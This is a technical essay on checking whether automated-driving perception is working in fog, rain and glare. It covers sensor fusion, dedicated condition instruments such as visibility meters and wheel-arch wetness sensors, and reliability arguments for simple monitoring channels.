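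In fog, radar remains informative while camera and lidar lose range together. K-Radar suggests that lidar can still help in moderate fog, but its benefit must shrink as the fog thickens. In the indoor test at Ingolstadt, which used very dense fog, the lidar lost most of its ground points while the radar still detected the car. Comparing the camera with lidar is therefore least reliable as a check on the camera in dense fog, when the vehicle most needs one. Comparing the camera with radar can still detect the camera's failure, provided there is an object for the radar to detect.

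Very heavy rain leaves the least usable sensor data because it degrades cameras, lidar and radar alike. The signal loss in the cloudburst at the English test site was enough to shorten a radar's range from 175 metres to 55 metres. A car that relied on such a radar, reacted in one second and braked at 5 m/s² could not safely exceed about 68 km/h.

Spray from lorries makes this worse. It causes a disagreement check to raise false alarms when it produces false lidar echoes, and to miss failures when it hides the lorry from both camera and lidar. Radar is probably affected least, but water also builds up on its cover. K-Radar has a rain category but no separate one for spray, and the sensors at the English site were stationary, so neither source measures how often all three modalities fail behind a lorry on a wet motorway.

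### How a fused network can undo the separation

Even if radar still detects the car in fog, the software may not act on the detection. Engineers distinguish three types of sensor fusion by the stage at which the data are combined. Early fusion combines raw or lightly processed data before one network analyses them. Mid-level fusion first processes each sensor's data separately, then merges the results inside the network. Late fusion keeps each sensor's data separate until near the end, and in its strictest form combines only finished lists of objects.

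Merging sensor data can suppress a sensor that is working correctly. For example, a fused network might learn to multiply the camera's evidence for a car by 0.8 and the radar's by 0.2, and to report a car if the sum exceeds 0.5. In clear weather, both sensors detect a car, each contributes its full weight, and the sum is 1. A metal plate on the road produces evidence only in the radar, so the sum is 0.2 and the network correctly reports no car. In fog, a real car also produces evidence only in the radar, so the sum is again 0.2 and the network misses the car.

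Some designs depend on the camera more directly. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that first finds the centres of objects in the camera image and then assigns radar detections to them. If the method misses a car's centre in the image, it has no object to assign that car's radar detection to.

Zhou and colleagues tested five other camera–radar systems, two that detect objects and three that estimate distances, by corrupting the data from one sensor at a time. The corruptions included blur that imitates dust or dirt on the lens. Corrupting the camera images severely degraded both tasks, even though the radar data were intact. Corrupting the radar data had smaller effects, especially on object detection. The researchers attribute the difference to the systems relying heavily on dense camera features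 and applying filters and confidence weights to sparse radar data.

This is good evidence that an intact radar doesn't automatically take over from a failing camera. It is more limited as evidence about weather, because the researchers simulated deliberate attacks rather than fog or rain. They also left out early fusion because they lacked reproducible code. Their one example of late fusion still merges features inside a network, so they didn't test combining separate object lists either.

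Networks don't reliably learn when to rely less on a sensor unless developers train them to. Park and colleagues had one version of L4DR learn a reliability map using only whether it detected cars correctly as the training signal. Its overall score fell from 78.6 to 76.4. When they also trained the map on images labelled as clear or fully covered, the score rose to 80.2, and adding tolerance for small misalignments between the sensors raised it to 82.0. In service, the network computes the map from the camera image alone, so a domain check based on the map would be another same-sensor check. Park and colleagues did not measure how often the map misses a blinded camera.

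Keeping the sensors separate lowers accuracy. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, a late-fusion system that combined the scores of separate camera and lidar detectors reached 66.7 on a 100-point scale similar to the one above, while four systems that merged features inside a network reached between 67.3 and 72.1. A manufacturer that separates the channels to make a safety argument may therefore get slightly worse perception in everyday driving. Separate channels may still not be independent, because networks trained on the same scenes tend to make the same mistakes, as Gottschalk and colleagues found with simple images.

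A vehicle can avoid much of this trade-off by driving on the fused result and running a separate radar detector beside it. The vehicle slows down if the radar detector tracks an object for several frames and the fused result doesn't contain it. This rule would sometimes slow the vehicle for metal plates and bridges, so developers would have to measure how often. They can test whether they need the rule by blanking only the camera images in recorded drives and counting the cars that the radar detector finds but the fused network no longer detects.

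## Separate instruments that measure the weather or the light

A vehicle can also carry an instrument that measures the fog, the rain or the light and plays no part in detecting other road users. Such a condition sensor can be far simpler than a perception system. Bad weather weakens a camera's signal but strengthens the signal of some condition sensors.

### What makes a channel separate

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) argue for such instruments in a set of safety-argument templates for Dstl, a British defence laboratory. They surround a machine-learned sensor with "guards", simpler monitors that trigger a recovery action such as slowing down. An environment guard detects conditions in which the sensor performs badly. Their simplest example is a photocell that detects when the light is too poor to fly a drone. The guards don't use machine learning because they need more assurance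 than the sensor they protect.

Separate hardware doesn't automatically make a guard independent. Engineers have to analyse how the sensor and the guard are separate in both architecture and function. Bloomfield and colleagues give a similar input data stream as an example of a common cause. They propose feeding the guard a different type of data, running it on a different computer, or accepting some dependence and allowing for it when estimating confidence.

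The aviation paper *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* sets stricter requirements for its independent sensing channel. Engineers must understand the conditions that degrade the learned component as rigorously as the monitor's assurance level demands, which in aviation can be the strictest of five levels. For runtime monitors in general, the paper also requires that a failure of the learned component never cause the monitor to fail, and that the monitor detect every such failure in all operating conditions. According to the paper, the first of these two requirements is achievable in principle, but it is unclear whether the second is. A photocell with its own wiring and processor could meet the first, but it can't detect every failure, because a camera can also fail in good light.

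Dirt or a broken wire lowers the photocell's reading, just as darkness does, so the drone stays on the ground. If engineers used the same photocell to detect glare, dirt would hide the glare. A safety argument therefore needs to cover which way an instrument errs when it is dirty or broken, as well as how accurate it is when clean.

### Glare

Many cars already have a light sensor behind the windscreen that switches on the headlights. Its photodiode produces a current proportional to the light falling on it. Brightness alone is a poor measure of glare, because a camera may work better at noon, with the sun overhead, than on a dimmer winter afternoon with the sun straight ahead.

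A clock and a satellite position give the missing direction, the sun's height and bearing, without any optical input. The light sensor then only has to detect whether cloud covers the sun. Suppose a domain excludes driving within 30 degrees of the sun's bearing while the sun is less than 15 degrees high. At a latitude of 50 degrees around the equinox, the sun stays that low for about 1.6 hours after sunrise and again before sunset. A vehicle that drives equally in all directions would lose about half an hour a day, but a commuter who drives east every morning could lose the whole trip.

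This check misses sunlight reflected from a wet road or a glass building. It also raises false alarms where hills or trees shade the road. A dirty light sensor could report cloud when the sun is out, so a cautious designer might ignore the sensor and accept false alarms on overcast days.

### Fog

Weather stations measure fog with forward-scatter meters. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains that a typical meter flashes a xenon lamp at a volume of air nearby and estimates the extinction coefficient, *β*, from the light scattered forward. The meter reports the distance over which a beam of light falls to 5% of its original strength. Campbell Scientific makes a meter that uses infrared light scattered at 42 degrees, with lenses that face downward to keep off dirt and snow.

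Almost no light reaches the receiver in clear air, so the fog creates the signal. The electronics can separate the lamp's flashes from steady sunlight, so backlit haze should affect the meter much less than it affects a camera. Visibility meters can have errors of about 20%. In the earlier example of backlit haze, the camera-based estimate left a gap of 45 metres with no alarm. With the threshold unchanged, a meter that overestimates by 20% would trigger at a true visibility of 125 metres, just before perception fails at 120 metres.

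Dirt on a forward-scatter meter reduces the light that leaves the lamp and the light that reaches the receiver. The meter then overestimates visibility, which is the dangerous direction to err. Smoke and dark dust have a similar effect because they absorb light that fog droplets would scatter.

A transmissometer measures how much of a beam reaches a receiver along a direct path. Dirt reduces the reading just as fog does, so the error is on the safe side. But at a visibility of 150 metres, fog would absorb or scatter only 2% of the beam over a one-metre path across the front of a car. A thin film of dirt could easily block as much, and the car would repeatedly stop when there was no fog.

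The patent *Device for visibility measurement for a motor vehicle* describes a light source and a sensor that work through the windscreen and measure the light returned by fog outside and by dirt on the glass. Dirt on the windscreen is therefore a coupling factor between the instrument and the camera, but a helpful one, because it raises the reading as fog does. No current production car appears to carry a dedicated visibility meter.

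Humidity and temperature sensors are cheaper, and many cars have them to control the heating and warn of ice. They are better at ruling fog out than at detecting it. Saturated air at 10°C contains about 9.4 grams of water vapour per cubic metre, and the droplets in dense fog add only a few tenths of a gram. A humidity error of 2% is about 0.2 grams, so the sensor can't distinguish dense fog from clear, damp air. A humidity reading of 60% makes fog very unlikely but doesn't rule out smoke or dust.

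### Heavy rain and wet roads

A windscreen rain sensor shines infrared light into the glass at an angle where the outer surface, when dry, reflects all of it. Raindrops on the glass let some of the light escape, and the wipers speed up as more escapes. In *Rainfall estimation using moving cars as rain gauges*, Rabiei, Haberlandt and colleagues (2013) tested such sensors in the laboratory to see whether cars could measure rainfall. EARTH Magazine's *Moving cars could help gauge rainfall* reports that the optical sensors gave more accurate measurements than the researchers' earlier method with the same rainfall simulator.

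A moving car meets more drops than a parked one, so its sensor overestimates the rain. The researchers studied this with a rotating device that collected drops at about the speed of a car. If drops fall at 6 m/s and the windscreen slopes at 30 degrees to the horizontal, a car at 30 m/s collects nearly four times as much water per second as a parked car, ignoring the air that carries some drops over the roof. An uncorrected sensor would raise the alarm too early, which is the safer error. If the software corrects for speed, a wrong speed signal can make the estimate too high or too low.

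The rain sensor measures water on a small patch of windscreen, which is relevant to a camera behind the same glass but much less so to a lidar in the radiator grille. Porsche's *High driving stability even in the rain* (2019) points out that water can also remain on the road after a shower has passed and the drops have gone from the glass. The eighth-generation Porsche 911, presented in November 2018, therefore uses acoustic sensors in the front wheel housings to detect spray.

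The supplier HELLA makes a wetness sensor that works this way. Its sensing element, according to HELLA (2022), is a piezoelectric film, which produces a voltage when vibrations bend it. Software removes other noises and calculates the depth of the water film. *Water Music*, an article in Porsche's magazine *Christophorus*, explains that sand, dirt and pebbles also strike the sensor but produce a different pattern of frequencies. HELLA's *Structural monitoring sensor*, a datasheet from August 2026, gives a minimum detection limit of 0.25 millimetres of water, although it also mentions reactions to a film of 0.1 millimetres. HELLA has validated wetness detection up to 180 km/h.

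A wheel-arch sensor can indicate that the road is wet enough for lorries to throw up spray, but it does not measure rain in the air or the view from a camera. It is nearly immune to glare and fog, and HELLA's product page *SHAKE* advertises detection "without optical restrictions". The same page lists the sensor's integrity level under ISO 26262 as ASIL A, the lowest of four, so a safety case that relied heavily on the sensor might need further evidence.

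| Condition | On-board instrument | Available in production cars | Likely effect of dirt | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | Clock, satellite position and light sensor | Yes, as separate parts | Hides the sun from the light sensor | Reflections and scattering in the windscreen |
| Fog | Forward-scatter meter | Apparently not | Fog looks thinner | Fog further ahead |
| Heavy rain | Windscreen rain sensor | Yes, to control wipers | May look like rain | Water on other sensors' covers |
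| Wet road and spray | Wheel-arch wetness sensor | Yes, since 2018 | May muffle the sound, though HELLA calls the sensor robust against dirt and ice | Rain and spray in the air |

Glare therefore has a practical instrument that needs little new hardware. Several instruments measure rain, but manufacturers designed them to control wipers or improve grip. A domain check would have to distinguish ordinary rain from rain at 100 mm/h, which also degrades radar. Of the three conditions, fog has the best-developed instrument outside the car, but its on-board instrument is the least practical.

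### The wetness sensor in Drive Pilot

Mercedes-Benz used a wheel-arch wetness sensor in Drive Pilot, an automated motorway system that let the driver look away from the road but had to be able to hand back control. *Introducing DRIVE PILOT* (Mercedes-Benz, 2023) explains that the system detected heavy rain, snowstorms and heavy fog with "several dedicated sensors" and by monitoring the performance of the vehicle's other sensors. In bad weather or on icy roads, the system would not start or prompted the driver to take over. Another Mercedes-Benz page about the system lists the wetness sensor among the additional sensors the company considers indispensable.

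The safety document lists radar, lidar, cameras, ultrasonic sensors, microphones and the road-moisture sensor. Only the road-moisture sensor measures an environmental condition rather than objects or sounds around the car. The domain check for fog therefore presumably relied on the same sensors as task perception, while the check for wet roads had its own instrument.

The California DMV, the state's vehicle regulator, allowed the system only on certain highways, in daylight and at up to 40 mph. In Germany it could reach 95 km/h, according to S&P Global (2026). Low speed shortens the stopping distance, which gives the domain check more margin.

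Dnistran reported in January 2026, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, that Mercedes-Benz had temporarily dropped Drive Pilot from its new cars. WardsAuto reports that the facelifted S-Class will instead have a system that the driver must supervise, while Mercedes-Benz develops a successor to Drive Pilot for speeds up to 81 mph. The company cited US regulation and the system's value to customers, not a problem with its sensors. BMW is also discontinuing its eyes-off system, and S&P Global gives limited usefulness and regular deactivation as reasons for customers' disappointment. A cautious domain check adds to those deactivations. Mercedes-Benz doesn't appear to have published how often the wetness sensor caused a deactivation, or how often it detected conditions that the other sensors missed.

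### A channel that may be perfect

The theoretical case for a simple instrument comes from Littlewood and Rushby's *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012). Their work grew out of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. One runs about 100,000 lines of code, so it was implausible to claim that its software had no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "possibly perfect" because engineers might reasonably argue that its design contains no dangerous fault.

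Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one demand. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails only if both channels fail, and B can fail only if it is imperfect. The probability of system failure is therefore at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
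2. Perfection is a fixed property of B, which doesn't change from one demand to the next. If *p*_A and *p*_B are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
3. The probability that both are true is therefore *p*_A × *p*_B, which is an upper limit on the probability of system failure.

This avoids assuming that the two channels' *failures* are independent. The bound holds even in the worst case, where an imperfect B fails every time A does. A perfect B won't fail even on difficult inputs that make A fail more often. The calculation doesn't use the covariance between the two channels' difficulty functions, which engineers would otherwise have to measure.

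But assessors don't know the two probabilities exactly, and a doubt about the safety requirements may lower their confidence in both channels. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes. With *C* at 1 in 100,000, *p*_A at 1 in 1,000 and *p*_B at 1 in 100, the system fails at most about twice in 100,000 demands, and half of that comes from *C*. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the approach to a "quasi-perfect" channel, but assessors' beliefs about the two channels can still depend on each other.

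For a monitor, the corresponding limit on the rate of undetected failures is *M* + *F* × *P*, where *F* is the failure rate of the main channel, *P* is the probability that the monitor is imperfect, and *M* covers failures of shared mechanisms such as sensors. A domain check with its own instrument seems to fit well, since its software may do little more than compare visibility with 150 metres.

### Why a physical instrument is not perfect

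The measurement can't be perfect, even if the comparison is. Littlewood and Rushby limit the claim of perfection to a monitor's response to the property it measures. How well that property represents the dangerous event varies from one demand to the next, so engineers have to treat it as a matter of reliability.

Their example is American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in May 1997. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and therefore as evidence of a faulty data bus. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor triggered a reset, and the pilots' main displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but the roll rate was a poor proxy for a bus fault.

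Visibility can be a poor proxy for perception failure as well. The formula needs another term, *s*, for the share of perception's out-of-domain failures in which the instrument's reading stays inside the limits. The rate of undetected failures is then at most

*M* + *F* × (*P* + *s*)

Suppose perception fails outside the domain once per 1,000 hours, and *P* is 1 in 1,000. The original formula, which ignores shared mechanisms, gives a limit of one undetected failure per million hours. If the instrument falsely reads "inside" in 3% of perception's failures, the limit rises to one per 32,000 hours. Proving the comparison software correct would barely change that figure.

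Dependence also returns through *s*, which is measured only when perception has failed. A forward-scatter meter may do well in thick fog, which blinds the camera but gives the meter a strong signal. It would do badly if slush covered both the camera and the meter. A manufacturer therefore still needs the joint test described earlier. The "possibly perfect" result mainly reduces doubt about the software.

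### Errors of the proxy

Perception can fail even when the visibility reading is exact. Sunshine on fog can halve a car's contrast without changing the visibility, and a cracked lens degrades the image even in clear air. Suitable threshold margins account for the lost contrast, but a domain check that reads the camera itself is better than any weather instrument for detecting a cracked lens.

The vehicle can use both the instrument and the camera-based check, and raise an alarm if either does. Even if the two are dependent, together they can't miss more of perception's failures than the better one does alone. If the instrument misses 10% of these failures and the camera-based check misses 30%, the pair misses at most 10%, and only 3% if their misses are independent given that perception has failed. Using both raises more false alarms, up to the sum of the two checks' false alarms.

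Ignoring a fog meter when the camera image looks clear might reduce false alarms, but it would make the meter useless when there is fog and the image still looks clear. Littlewood and Rushby describe a similar rule on an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005. The tanks feeding those engines had run dry, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. A separate computer monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning system disregarded its alarm unless both main fuel computers had failed. One of them passed as healthy even though its commands never reached the pumps. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the rule was probably there to prevent false alarms.

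### Local readings and unlisted conditions

The instrument measures air at the vehicle, while the danger may be 150 metres ahead. Motion helps a little, since a car at 30 m/s samples 120 metres of air in four seconds, whereas a fixed meter in a light wind of 2 m/s needs a minute, but the car has already passed through that air. A condition sensor can detect fog that thickens gradually, and it can keep a vehicle from starting or continuing a journey in widespread fog. It can't warn of a sudden fog bank in time, but another vehicle or a roadside station could. Spray from a lorry can cause a false alarm by surrounding the meter while the air above the road is clear.

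An instrument also covers only conditions that someone thought to list. A safe design that relies on a domain monitor needs a complete definition of the operating domain, which the aviation paper describes as problematic for perception. This is a serious objection for the safety of the whole vehicle, but less so for the domain check, which only has to enforce stated limits. But physical measurements cover more than labels do. A visibility meter responds to smoke that no classifier was trained to recognise, although its reading may be too high. It won't respond to an overturned lorry or a snow-covered lane marking on a sunny morning, so it can't replace monitors for unfamiliar scenes.

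### Shared glass, power and washer fluid

A light sensor and a rain sensor often sit behind the same windscreen as the camera, sometimes in the same housing, so frost on the glass can affect all three. Moving the instrument outside removes the windscreen as a coupling factor but exposes it to mud. If one washer tank supplies every cover, an empty tank leaves them all dirty. A dirty cover is the dangerous case for a forward-scatter meter, so the meter needs a way to measure the dirt on its own lenses.

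Power and data failures are easier to handle. HELLA's wetness sensor draws about 20 milliamps from the car's 12-volt supply and sends its readings over a data link. If the supply fails, the readings stop, and the vehicle can treat the missing data as an alarm. The vehicle still needs enough power to stop safely, and Mercedes-Benz's *Redundancy for safe conditionally automated driving* (2022) describes duplicate power supplies, brakes and steering for that purpose. A frozen reading is harder to detect than a missing one, so each message should carry a counter or a time stamp.

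### Whether a monitor must be less capable

Measuring light is far easier than finding pedestrians. Direct sunlight is roughly 10,000 times as bright as street lighting, so a photocell with a 20% error can still easily tell day from night. The objection from model-centred assurance, that a monitor will be less capable than the main system, is reasonable when both have to find pedestrians, but it is weaker when the monitor only has to measure light.

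Engineers can also test a simple instrument much more thoroughly than a pedestrian detector. A visibility meter that covers 10 to 2,000 metres has about 530 levels to test if each is 1% higher than the last. A laboratory could check every level at several temperatures and with several amounts of dirt on the lenses. Pedestrians vary in clothing, posture, distance and background, which gives too many combinations to test them all.
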